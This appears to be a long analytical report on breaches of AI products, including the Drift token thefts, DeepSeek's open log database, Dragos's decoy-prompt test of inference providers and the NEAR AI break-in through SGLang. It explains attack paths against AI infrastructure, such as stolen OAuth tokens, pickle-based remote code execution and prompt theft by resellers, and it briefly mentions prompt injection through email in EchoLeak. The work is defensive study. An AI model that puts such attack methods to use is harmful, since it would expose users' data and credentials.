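The final export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, so an alarm set off by it would almost certainly have come too late for anyone to stop it. An alarm at the login on 12 August would have given staff about 21 hours before the attacker began taking case data, and four and a half days before the full export.

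Such an alarm could have been simple. Salesloft later said that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known list of internet addresses, and that customers should treat any other successful connection with a Drift token as suspicious. Cloudflare now recommends restricting suppliers' connections by address. Allowing only Drift's addresses would have blocked the attacker's logins to Cloudflare, which came from servers rented from AWS and the hosting company DigitalOcean. It might not have stopped this attacker for good, since someone with access to Drift's own environment could perhaps have sent the queries from there.

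Companies mostly designed their login checks for people. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths* (2026) explains that requests from an approved integration blend into normal automated traffic and set off no sign-in alarm. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes attackers copying records in bulk without causing the usual "sign-in anomalies". For customers who have Salesforce's event-monitoring product, Microsoft and Salesforce have since added monitoring that links each request to a particular application and its permissions.

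### What the logs preserved

The attacker deleted Cloudflare's export job 24 seconds after it finished. This removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare used the remaining logs to reconstruct the theft, often to the second. Larsen and colleagues found that the attacker had deleted query jobs without affecting the underlying logs. They advised other victims to search Salesforce's event records and ask Salesforce for the exact queries the attacker ran.

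Cloudflare's logs therefore showed what had happened, whereas Microsoft 365 Copilot could leave actions out of its audit records. However, Cloudflare's monitoring did not alert it to the breach. It learned of the breach from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, six days after the export. Salesloft had revoked the tokens and posted a public notice on 20 August, but Cloudflare had no reason to connect the notice with its own systems.

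Cloudflare also learned from the logs that the attacker had taken the subject lines and text of support cases, along with customers' contact details, but no attachments. To limit what the attacker could do next, staff searched the same text for secrets, as the attacker presumably would. They found 104 Cloudflare API tokens and replaced them all, and they saw no suspicious activity linked to any of them. Cloudflare notified the affected customers on 2 September.

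Cloudflare could replace the tokens it had issued, but customers had to change any passwords for other companies' services that they had pasted into support requests. In IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026), Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni says that such stolen secrets remain valid until each customer replaces them. IT Brew also reports that the food-delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and extortion demands in January 2026, and that BleepingComputer had traced the attack to data from the Drift thefts. By February, Salesforce had restored its connections with Salesloft's other products but still barred Drift.

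### Companies with less to lose

Sophos, a security company, used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce. According to Sophos' *Salesloft Drift security incident* (2025), this greatly reduced the risk to customer data. Sophos still had to replace its Drift-related secrets and check with three other suppliers, one of which had not replied when Sophos published the notice.

Secureworks, which Sophos owns, shut down Drift and all its connections in April 2025. The intruder was already in Salesloft's GitHub account by then, but the thefts from Salesforce did not begin until August. Secureworks was probably lucky with the timing, but removing unused connections is an easy precaution for anyone to take. Using Drift without connections takes more work, because staff then have to look up visitors and enter their details by hand.

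The damage from the Drift Email tokens was small for a similar reason. The attacker could read only the mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not the others in the same organisation.

### An AI attack or an ordinary breach?

The attacker used a code repository, a cloud account and stored tokens. The same attack would have worked if Drift had been a contact form with the same connection to Salesforce. Much of the early coverage still treated Drift as an AI story. The headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* links the thefts to a "third-party AI agent", which could give the impression that the agent had misbehaved.

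Klue, a market intelligence platform, suffered a similar theft in June 2026. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that attackers got in with an old credential for an integration that Klue had abandoned. They changed Klue's code to collect customers' OAuth tokens, then used them to copy sales data from Salesforce and other services. The security company Huntress had business contacts and price quotes stolen and received an extortion demand. In November 2025 attackers had also reached more than 200 Salesforce systems through applications from Gainsight, another business-software company, and none of these thefts depended on manipulating a model.

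Mandiant's repairs at Drift were also conventional. They included replacing credentials, tightening access to GitHub and AWS, and improving the logs. These repairs would not have fixed the cause if it had been prompt injection.

The argument for calling it an AI attack is that an AI assistant like Drift needs more access to customer data than a simpler tool does. A contact form can add a new record to Salesforce without being able to read the existing ones, but an assistant that recognises customers has to read some information about them. Salesloft's other AI agents, which the attack did not affect, use data copied from customers' sales records to research accounts and people, identify buyers and personalise emails. As companies use assistants for more of this work, they will grant them more access, and a supplier that holds the tokens for hundreds of such assistants will become a more attractive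 target.

This explains why Drift had access to customer records, but not why it had so much access. Recognising a visitor might require a name, an email address and an account. Drift's credential also let the attacker export the text of Cloudflare's support cases in bulk, and it is hard to see why an assistant that put website visitors in touch with Cloudflare needed that. Limiting the credential to what the assistant needed, following the principle of least privilege, would have kept the assistant working and left the attacker much less to steal.

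The Drift breach is best classed as a conventional attack on an AI application. A count of attacks on AI products should include it, provided that stolen credentials are listed separately from manipulated models. The breach fits two of the weaknesses that AWS names, exposed personal data and poor monitoring. Weak oversight of decisions played no part, because the assistant made no decision that affected the theft.

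### Context.ai and Vercel in 2026

A well-documented theft of tokens from an AI product in 2026 began at Context.ai, which offered consumers a set of AI office tools. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment, shut the environment down and informed one affected customer. The web hosting company Vercel contacted Context.ai in April. Only then, according to Context.ai's *Security Update*, did it learn that the intruder had probably also taken some consumer users' OAuth tokens.

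At least one Vercel employee had signed up for the tools with a work account. Trend Micro lists as confirmed that the intruder used a stolen token to enter the employee's Google Workspace account, and from there Vercel's internal systems. The intruder then began listing customers' environment variables, settings in which developers often keep API keys. A claim that someone was selling Vercel's data came only from the supposed seller, and Trend Micro marks it as unverified.

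Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls this a double supply chain attack, because the intruder went from Context.ai to Vercel and then to Vercel's customers. Vercel (2026) later found a few more compromised accounts. It completed its repairs and closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

Attackers also steal keys to AI services for the computing time. *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a breach at OpenCode, which makes an AI coding tool, may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of its console's users. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers collecting AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", running models at someone else's expense, as METR's attacker did.

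### What testing the model would have missed

Suppose a company had assessed only Drift's model before buying the product. Its testers would have tried prompt injections in the chat window and checked whether the assistant's replies contained private information or false promises. Even if the assistant had passed every test, the attacker would still have taken the company's records, because no step of the attack involved the chat window.

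The assessment also needed to cover the token. Someone should have listed every record its holder could read, checked whether it worked from any IP address, and decided who would get an alert if its use changed. At Cloudflare, this would probably have shown that the token gave access to support cases. It would also have raised the question of what customers had written in those cases, which has nothing to do with AI but determined how much harm the theft could do.

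The intrusion began in Salesloft's GitHub account, which customers could not have inspected. But customers can assume that any supplier's token may be stolen and limit the damage in advance. They also need a way to cut off the supplier's access themselves, without waiting for the supplier to warn them.

A threat model of the AI products Vercel had bought would not have included Context.ai, because Vercel was not a customer. To cover that case, administrators have to control which outside applications employees may connect to their work accounts.

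## DeepSeek and the Dragos test: prompts and chat records exposed by AI providers

The Drift thieves searched old support requests for passwords that customers had typed into them. People type similar things into AI chats, and the company running the chat often keeps a copy. In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left chat records in a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password.

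DeepSeek had just become famous for its R1 model when Wiz's researchers checked how much of its network outsiders could reach. They found about 30 web addresses, most of them for ordinary pages such as the chatbot and its documentation. Two also led to a ClickHouse database, a type companies often use to store and analyse logs. The database had a page where any visitor could type commands into a browser. Fortune (2025) quotes a statement that the search took "minutes".

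One table, log_stream, held more than a million entries going back to 6 January 2025. They included users' chats in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. The number of entries doesn't show how many conversations were exposed, because one exchange can produce several log lines and other lines record only server activity. Wiz doesn't say how many people were affected.

Visitors had full control of the database, so they could have read, changed or deleted records. Wiz thought they might also have been able to take passwords and files from the server itself, depending on the settings. Wiz did not try this, and stopped after listing what the database contained.

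DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz warned it. It is not known how long the database had been open or whether anyone else had found it. The date of the oldest entry doesn't show when the exposure began, because DeepSeek might have deleted earlier entries or opened the database after that date. Wiz used routine methods that criminals also use, so it is quite possible that someone else found the database first. Because there is no known victim, the case is closer to a demonstration than to a compromise.

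DeepSeek left its logs where strangers could read them. Engineers keep logs to find faults, but these also contained a copy of users' conversations.

### Vyro AI: a week of logs, open for two months

Keeping logs for less time can limit what a leak exposes, but even a few days of logs can contain a lot of data. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* describes an unprotected server belonging to Vyro AI, a Pakistani company that makes the image generator ImagineArt and two chatbots. The server held 116 gigabytes of logs, including users' prompts, from only the previous two to seven days.

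Cybernews found the server in April 2025. Search engines for internet-connected devices had listed it since mid-February, so anyone could have been reading it for about nine weeks. If a service keeps logs for *R* days and an intruder returns regularly for *T* days, the intruder can collect *R* + *T* days of records. Cutting retention from 30 days to seven reduces the loss from a single visit by 77%, but over nine weeks it reduces the total by only about 25%, from 93 days of records to 70.

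Vyro AI's logs also contained users' login tokens. A thief could have used a token to open the user's account and read the full chat history, even if the logs were kept only briefly. Providers should therefore never log tokens.

### McHire: records reachable and records viewed

Reports of an exposure usually lead with the number of records someone could have opened, which may be far higher than the number anyone opened. In July 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry described how they got into McHire, a site where a chatbot named Olivia handles job applications for McDonald's restaurants. They logged in to a test account with "123456" as both user name and password. They could then open other people's applications by changing the applicant number in a request. The numbers ran to about 64 million, though this counts applications, and one person can apply several times. They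 viewed seven records, five of which contained personal information. Paradox.ai, which makes Olivia, said, based on its records, that no other outsider had used the account.

### How Dragos planted its decoys

A researcher can find an open database from outside, but customers can't directly see whether someone is copying their prompts at a provider. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, used decoys to test for such copying. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports that his team put decoys in two million prompts and found three breached providers, stolen prompts and privacy settings that providers had ignored.

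The team sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a web address and credentials that appeared nowhere else. Faisal's *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (2026) reports that the decoys included AWS keys, server passwords and references to private code repositories, and that each was used in only one prompt to one provider. The AWS keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that recorded everything a visitor did. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains that Dragos could match any use of a key to the exact prompt, model, route and privacy setting.

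A prompt often passes through several companies. A router such as OpenRouter gives developers a single connection to many models. It forwards each request to an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its servers, and that provider may forward it again. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that every company on the route can see the whole prompt and response.

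Dragos mapped these routes in two ways. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own internet address. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests to trigger errors. A router wraps any error it receives from the next company in an error of its own, and the layers show which companies handled the request. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

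Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes a 2024 test in which Permiso, another security company, published a decoy AWS key on GitHub to see what thieves would do with it. Thieves picked it up within minutes and used it to run a sexual role-play service, with more than 75,000 requests to the models in two days. Moore's keys, by contrast, were in private requests that nobody outside the chain of providers should have seen.

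### The stolen keys

Dragos found that attackers had stolen prompts from at least three hosting providers, beginning in mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the attacker took a couple of hundred AWS keys during a few short periods in late October. Some of the prompts stolen from the other two providers carried a Zero Data Retention (ZDR) flag, a setting meant to stop a provider from storing the prompt or response after processing it.

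The rate of about one in 10,000, from a couple of hundred keys out of two million prompts, makes theft look rarer than it was, because the attacker took every request that Dragos sent to that provider during those periods. Real customers were using the same service, and Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the attackers almost certainly copied their prompts too. That seems right, since a thief could not easily have picked out only the decoys, but nobody has published a count of victims.

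The attackers tried some keys within hours. They looked for stored files and further secrets, tried to switch on AI models in the AWS accounts, and tried to add their own users so that they could return. Altogether they made tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Keys sent to two providers came into use together from the same rented server, so one attacker had probably broken into both. In November this attacker also used ARTEX, the tool from the Chainstack break-in, but only to check that previously stolen keys still worked.

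### Resellers and a Chinese laboratory

Sellers of model access can also read prompts without breaking in. Dragos found an open marketplace where sellers offered models at the lowest price, then logged and kept what customers sent. The people who used the decoys Dragos had put in its prompts appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into a login for one of Dragos's servers. Some customers had not chosen the marketplace, but a model router was quietly forwarding part of its traffic there. The router's operator told Dragos that it had stopped doing so.

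Dragos also found that systems at an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to the laboratory's models between July and October. For prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR), the share was about two-thirds, so the settings evidently gave little protection. Prompts sent to American providers that resell the laboratory's models led to the same kind of visits.

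Someone posted one of these addresses in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the address, so KBY Technologies concludes that the person had a stored copy of the full prompt. A saved list of web addresses would explain this equally well.

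OpenRouter responded on 22 November by removing three providers and withdrawing the ZDR label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's connection for one model. It notified customers who might be affected and said the test had shown no breach of its own systems. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three removed providers are the three that attackers had breached. OpenRouter had also warned users by email that a third party might have read prompts sent to models from MiniMax, a Chinese company. The evidence was that somebody had opened test links 40 to 130 hours after the researcher sent them, according to *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026).

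MiniMax replied two days after OpenRouter's announcement. It said its security monitoring had copied web addresses from some requests, including ZDR requests, into its logs and had automatically opened some of them. It found no sign that prompts or responses had reached outsiders. MiniMax's explanation is plausible because security software often opens links to check them, and Dragos also recorded large American providers returning to fetch links. But a private web address can itself be a secret, because some documents are open to anyone who has the link. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

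### What a decoy can and cannot prove

Anyone who uses a secret that existed in only one prompt must have obtained it from a copy of that prompt, unless the secret leaked from Dragos itself. A leak at Dragos is unlikely because the stolen keys came from one provider during a few short periods. If someone had stolen the team's list of secrets, the keys would probably have come from many providers and dates.

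Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, to narrow down which company on the route leaked a prompt, since a used decoy does not show this by itself. If strangers use only the decoys sent through one reseller, the leak is probably on that reseller's part of the route. It could still be at a company further along that only this reseller uses, which is a real possibility because several hundred routes include an unidentified system.

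The method is also weaker at showing how a prompt leaked. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they entered the provider's system, and KBY Technologies adds that a retention setting could not have protected them. KBY's claim holds if the attacker was intercepting live traffic, but if the attacker was reading a log of incoming requests, a setting that really stopped the provider from storing them would have prevented the theft.

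The strength of the evidence also depends on the kind of decoy. An automatic scanner can open a web address without anyone seeing the prompt, but someone who tries a password on a server is plainly trying to get in. An unused decoy proves very little, because a thief may want only medical details or source code, may recognise the trap, or may be saving the key for later. Dragos's counts are therefore minimums for the services it tested and can't be extended to others. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* rightly points out that the study does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations.

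Dragos sells security products, and outsiders can't check its account of the three breaches while the providers remain unnamed. But MiniMax has confirmed that its systems opened links from ZDR requests, and OpenRouter has begun adapting the method for its own regular tests.

### Four routes by which personal data escapes

Most of Dragos's decoys were credentials, but prompts can also contain personal data, such as a customer's name or illness. This data can leak from an AI application through stored records, as at DeepSeek, through a supplier that handles the request, or in the model's answer, as in EchoLeak. Users may also paste it into a service that should never have received it. SC Media's *Leaky chatbots* gives the example of Samsung employees who put confidential semiconductor code into ChatGPT while looking for bugs.

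The table rates three common remedies against each route. Redaction means removing sensitive details from text before the application sends or stores it.

| Route | Redaction | Short retention | Contractual limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored records | Good for keys and card numbers, poor for the rest of a conversation | Good against a single visit, weak against a long one | Weak |
| A supplier in the chain | Good for whatever it removes | Helps with old copies, not with live interception | Useful if someone tests them |
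| The model's answer | Good only if the model can do its job without the data | Little effect on data in current use | None against an outside attacker |
| Users' own pasting | Catches familiar formats | Limits how long the supplier has the text | Useful if staff keep to approved services |

**Redaction** usually relies on patterns. An AWS key has a recognisable form, so a program can find it and replace it with a placeholder. This would have kept many of the API keys out of DeepSeek's logs. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* warns that such filters miss sensitive data that doesn't look like a key. "My manager doesn't know I'm having chemotherapy" contains no name or number, but colleagues could easily identify the writer from the rest of the chat. A model can catch more of these sentences than pattern matching, but if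 another company runs the model, the operator has to send the unredacted text to one more supplier.

An operator that redacts only its own logs still sends the original text to every company that handles the prompt. If it redacts the outgoing prompt but not its logs, the original may remain in its own records, which is where DeepSeek's chat data was exposed.

**Short retention** has to cover every copy. The application, the router and the inference provider may each keep one, and Cybernews reports that providers keep prompts for days, months or indefinitely. An operator that deletes its own logs after a week gains little if a supplier keeps the same text for a year. Deletion also does not cancel a stolen key, as with the secrets in the Drift data. Strangers were still using Dragos's decoys in November, four months after the earliest theft.

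**Contractual limits** include zero data retention (ZDR) terms and promises not to train on customers' data. They apply only to the companies that agreed to them, and a reseller further along the request's route may not have agreed to any. Customers can also misunderstand the settings they choose. On OpenRouter, opting out of training excludes providers that train on prompts but not providers that store them. Excluding providers that store prompts requires a separate setting, which allows data collection by default.

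Law can fill some of the gap. In mainland China, rules in force since August 2023 forbid providers of public AI services from unlawfully keeping records that could identify a user or unlawfully passing users' input to others. The rules cover only services offered to the public within mainland China, so they may not protect a foreign developer whose prompts end up there through a reseller. Hong Kong also tells its officials not to enter classified or personal data into external AI platforms, and Taiwan has similar guidelines for its Executive Yuan. Such restrictions work better when staff have an approved tool that does the same job.

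A contract with an AI provider is more useful if the customer can check that the provider is keeping to it. Moore recommends that companies plant decoy keys in their own prompts and treat any use of one as an incident. Companies would need to send decoys often, because the thefts in late October happened in short periods. If a company sent one every six hours, a theft lasting an hour would have only a one-in-six chance of capturing one, and the decoy would reveal the theft only if the thief tried the key.

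### Sending less and keeping less

Data minimisation, collecting and keeping only what a task requires, protects against more of these routes than any filter, because nobody can steal details that the application never sent or stored. When a customer asks the shop's assistant about a parcel, the model needs only the courier's status and perhaps the delivery date. The application can look up the order itself and add the customer's name to the finished reply, so the address and card details never reach the model or the company that runs it.

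This is harder when the question is about the sensitive material itself, as when someone who wants help with a medical letter has to show the model the letter. The operator can then send prompts through fewer companies by dealing directly with a large provider or, for the most sensitive work, run a model on its own machines. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* gives $6,950 as the price of the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list, excluding the cost of maintenance staff. Running the model in-house keeps both the prompts and the logs there, but the operator can still make the same mistake with the logs that DeepSeek made.

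Keeping less data also makes abuse harder to detect. Permiso investigated several organisations whose AWS accounts thieves had used to run models. None had switched on full logging of prompts and answers, so they couldn't tell what the thieves had been doing. A reasonable compromise is to keep the time, account, model, tools used and amount of text for months, since the operator can detect most misuse from these and they contain little personal data. The operator can keep the full text for a few days in a separate store that few people can open, and longer only for conversations under investigation.

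## NEAR AI: a break-in through the software that runs the model

A prompt may pass through several companies before it reaches an inference server, where a program called an inference engine passes it to the model and returns the answer. NEAR AI rents out these servers and advertises them as private. On Sunday 8 November 2026, an attacker broke into one through a flaw in its inference engine, the open-source program SGLang.

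According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published the next day, the flaw let the attacker run code on one server and move from there into the company's other systems. One of these belonged to Private Chat, a product NEAR AI had already retired. The attacker downloaded about 100 users' names and email addresses from it, and in some cases their plan and account balance. The attacker also took the chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents on an older deployment, and the break-in exposed logs containing two customers' API keys. The attacker could also have read customers' requests while the server was processing them, including requests in a confidential mode that should have hidden them even from NEAR AI.

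NEAR AI revoked every session and administrator credential, replaced the agents' tokens, took Private Chat offline and installed a fix for SGLang on all its inference servers. The Block reports that the company also paused its cloud service during the investigation. The attacker apparently had access for about a day, compared with months at Salesloft. NEAR AI hasn't explained what alerted it, or how the attacker got from the inference server to the other systems.

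### Remote code execution in inference engines

A remote code execution flaw lets an attacker make a server run a program of their choice by sending it data over the network. That program can do whatever the server's own software can do, which may include reading the server's memory, opening stored credentials and connecting to other machines. The attacker doesn't have to mislead the model, and the model may never see the data.

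A common cause in inference engines is pickle, a format Python programs use to pass objects to one another. A pickled object can contain instructions that run as soon as another program loads it, so loading one from an untrusted source is dangerous. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports that the security company Oligo found several engines using nearly identical code to load pickled objects from a network connection that required no login.

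Meta had already fixed the mistake in its own software, but other projects had the same code, sometimes because developers had copied it. A file in SGLang has a note that it came from another engine, vLLM, and the makers of a third engine borrowed from both. By November 2025, Nvidia had fixed its version, SGLang's fixes were incomplete, and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve had none. The mistake spread because AI projects were developing quickly and reusing one another's code, although the mistake itself has nothing to do with AI.

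### Which flaw the attacker used

NEAR AI has not publicly identified the flaw. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that the company gave no CVE number (the public reference for a flaw) and no list of affected versions. The company also hasn't said whether the SGLang project has released a fix. NEAR AI had a fix for its own servers by 9 November, but there is no public date for when other operators could get one. Withholding the details makes sense while other operators are exposed, but without a version number they can't tell whether their own servers are affected.

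SGLang had several known flaws. On 20 April 2026 researchers disclosed one that let an attacker prepare a malicious model and run code on any server that used the model in a certain way. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, got no response about it from SGLang's maintainers. CERT/CC then published *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) on 18 May.

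On 30 July CERT/CC announced six more flaws, three of which allowed remote code execution. It had again failed to coordinate with the maintainers, and no patches were available. The maintainers had started replacing pickle with a safer format, but the unsafe setting was still the default. One of the July flaws affected an optional debugging feature. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) listed a critical flaw in the same feature, present in every version from 0.5.10 to 0.5.22. This may be the July flaw under a second number, in which case it had gone unfixed for 11 weeks.

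Nobody has published evidence linking any of these flaws to NEAR AI. The company reported the flaw used in the break-in to the SGLang project, which suggests it believed the flaw was new. If it was new, there was no update NEAR AI could have installed before the attack.

### Why the protected hardware did not help

NEAR AI's confidential mode relies on confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but a program has to decrypt the data before using it, and whoever controls the machine can then usually read it. Confidential computing puts the program and its data in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The operating system, other programs and the company's administrators can't read what is inside. The hardware can also produce a signed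 record of the software it has loaded, which customers can check before they send any data.

A model needs the request in readable form, so SGLang had to run inside the TEE and handle the decrypted text there. By taking over SGLang, the attacker gained the same access to that text. The hardware could not distinguish SGLang's normal operation from SGLang running the attacker's code. A signed statement would not have warned customers either, because it would have correctly confirmed that the server had loaded the published software, which included the flaw.

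NEAR AI explains that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host machine, but not from a vulnerability in the software running inside the protected environment. It helps against a dishonest employee or someone who takes over the host. But customers could easily take a promise that the company can't see their data to mean that nobody can.

Some of the people affected may never have heard of NEAR AI. The browser maker Brave wrote in October that its assistant, Leo, ran chats with one model in a TEE operated by NEAR AI. According to The Hacker News, NEAR AI hasn't said whether any of those chats went through the affected server. It contacted users if it had confirmed that the attacker accessed their account details or agents, and told everyone else that they didn't need to do anything. That advice was too reassuring for anyone who had sent a password or a medical letter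 in confidential mode on 8 November. If NEAR AI keeps no record of who sends confidential requests, it may not be able to warn those people individually, but it could have warned all its customers.

### The new flaw and the leftovers

The attacker got in through the SGLang flaw, so without it none of the harm would have happened that day. But most of the harm also depended on something NEAR AI had left running or written down.

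| Harm | Status | What it needed besides the flaw | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers reading requests on the server | Possible | Nothing | Fixing or disabling the vulnerable function |
| Theft of about 100 users' account details | Confirmed | A retired product's system that was still running | Shutting it down and deleting the data, or cutting its connection to the inference server |
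| Theft of data from 18 agents | Confirmed | An older deployment outside the TEE | Closing the deployment, or cutting the same kind of connection |
| Exposure of two customers' API keys | Confirmed | Logs that contained the keys | Removing keys before writing the logs |

Every confirmed loss could therefore have been avoided without knowing about the flaw. The requests are the exception, and they may also be the most serious loss, since a single confidential prompt could contain something much more damaging than about 100 names and email addresses. Nobody can say how many requests the attacker saw, if any.

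Private Chat is the clearest example of a leftover system. NEAR AI had retired the product but left some of the systems behind it running until after the attack. A retired product brings in little or no revenue to justify the risk, but criminals can still use its account records. A fraudulent email is more convincing when it mentions the recipient's real plan and balance, and NEAR AI warned its users to be careful with such messages.

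It is less certain that moving the 18 agents into a TEE would have protected their data. The hardware would have kept out someone who had taken over the host machine, but not someone who connected to an agent with a valid token. NEAR AI replaced all the agents' tokens but did not say whether the attacker had used any.

### CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of software flaws for which it has evidence of real attacks, so an entry is better evidence of harm than an advisory or a honeypot's count of probes. Federal civilian agencies must fix each listed flaw by a set date.

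Langflow, a tool for building AI agents and workflows, has at least four entries in CISA's catalog. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* covers the first two. Langflow's developers had fixed the first flaw by requiring a login for one function. The second flaw was in another function, which has to work without a login because it serves workflows that their owners have made public. That function also accepted code from strangers. Agencies had two weeks to fix the second flaw, according to a copy of CISA's data kept by the vulnerability database GCVE (2026).

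ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity team, reported the later two flaws in *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026) and *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026). The Langflow flaw in the second notice affected versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 and again required no login.

eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports a September batch that included LiteLLM, the package that attackers had backdoored in March. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) describes a flaw that lets anyone write files to a server used for labelling medical images.

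| Software | Main use | Added to CISA's catalogue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Building AI agents and workflows | May 2025 | Security Affairs |
| Langflow | | 25 March 2026 | GCVE |
| Langflow | | By 9 July 2026 | ThaiCERT |
| Langflow | | By 6 August 2026 | ThaiCERT |
| LiteLLM | Connecting applications to models | By 4 September 2026 | eSecurity Planet |
| Kestra | Running automated workflows | By 4 September 2026 | eSecurity Planet |
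| Starlette | Building web services | By 4 September 2026 | eSecurity Planet |
| MONAI Label | Labelling medical images for AI | By 26 November 2026 | Suriq |

Six of these eight entries are for software made for AI. The other two, Kestra and Starlette, are general tools that AI products also use, and their entries don't show what the victims were using them for. The table isn't a complete list of AI software in the catalogue, and it can't show a trend. CISA doesn't publish the number of victims, and the date of an entry may be much later than the first attack.

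The entries in CISA's catalogue show that attackers have repeatedly used flaws in AI software against real systems. NEAR AI's case adds a victim's account of what it lost. CISA lists only flaws with a CVE number, so it can't add the SGLang flaw until someone identifies it publicly.

### Stealing computing power, keys and models

Attackers may want an AI server for its computing power rather than its data. Large models need expensive processors, which a thief can use to run models or mine cryptocurrency. Attackers can also get computing power by stealing a key, as METR's attacker did, using up credits worth an average of nearly $29,000 a day. Reports of similar thefts usually don't include a cost.

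LiteLLM is an attractive target because it stores keys for many providers in one place. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reports two flaws that the security company Check Point found in LiteLLM. One let users with few permissions access administrator functions. The other could make LiteLLM send a request, with a provider's key attached, to a server the attacker controlled. LiteLLM's makers fixed both flaws in version 1.83.9, and TechRadar mentions no victims.

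A third possibility is to steal the model itself. One of the SGLang flaws that CERT/CC announced in July let outsiders copy all of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if the operator had set no API keys. This would do little harm to the many SGLang users who run models anyone can download, such as Qwen or DeepSeek, but much more to a company that had trained a private model on its own data.

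NEAR AI hasn't reported any theft of computing power, but anyone who found the two exposed keys could have run models at those customers' expense until the company revoked the keys. Such theft shows up in usage figures, so an operator can limit it with a spending cap and an alarm. Neither helps against an attacker who only reads other people's requests, because that adds nothing to the bill.

### Whether AI systems need new defences

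In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) argue that established ways of assessing risk don't fully capture the threats to systems built on language models. They modelled a healthcare assistant with access to patients' records and mapped the steps an attacker would need to interfere with treatment, leak records or make the service unavailable. These steps included conventional attacks such as stealing a credential, technical attacks on the model, and manipulation through prompts.

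In a simplified example, an attacker who wants records must first gain control of what goes into the prompt, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, and then inject an instruction. A defence at either step makes the attack harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi found that different kinds of attack often passed through the same few points, such as login checks and connections to tools, where one defence can work against several of them. They based this on severity scores and assumptions rather than attacks on a working system, but it suggests that conventional defences can do a lot even against attacks specific to AI.

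At NEAR AI, the shared point was the inference server's connection to other systems. An inference server must receive requests and return answers, but it has no obvious need to contact a retired chat product. Blocking that traffic would probably have protected the 100 users, and perhaps the 18 agents too. This technique, called network segmentation, is much older than language models. CERT/CC had recommended it to SGLang users in July, and had also advised them to turn off functions they didn't use.

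Patching is a less reliable defence. It works for MONAI Label, where Suriq advises upgrading to version 0.8.8, and for the LiteLLM flaws that Check Point found. But the SGLang project had no patches for the July flaws when they became public, and NEAR AI's flaw was probably new, so an operator that had installed every update promptly could still have suffered the same break-in. Operators therefore need to plan for the inference engine to be compromised.

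NEAR AI had adopted a newer defence, confidential computing, while leaving a retired product online. Prompt injection does need defences designed for it. Segmentation and timely software updates would not have stopped EchoLeak, in which an attacker only needed to send an email that Copilot would read. But the NEAR AI break-in is poor evidence for buying new defences before older measures like these are in place.

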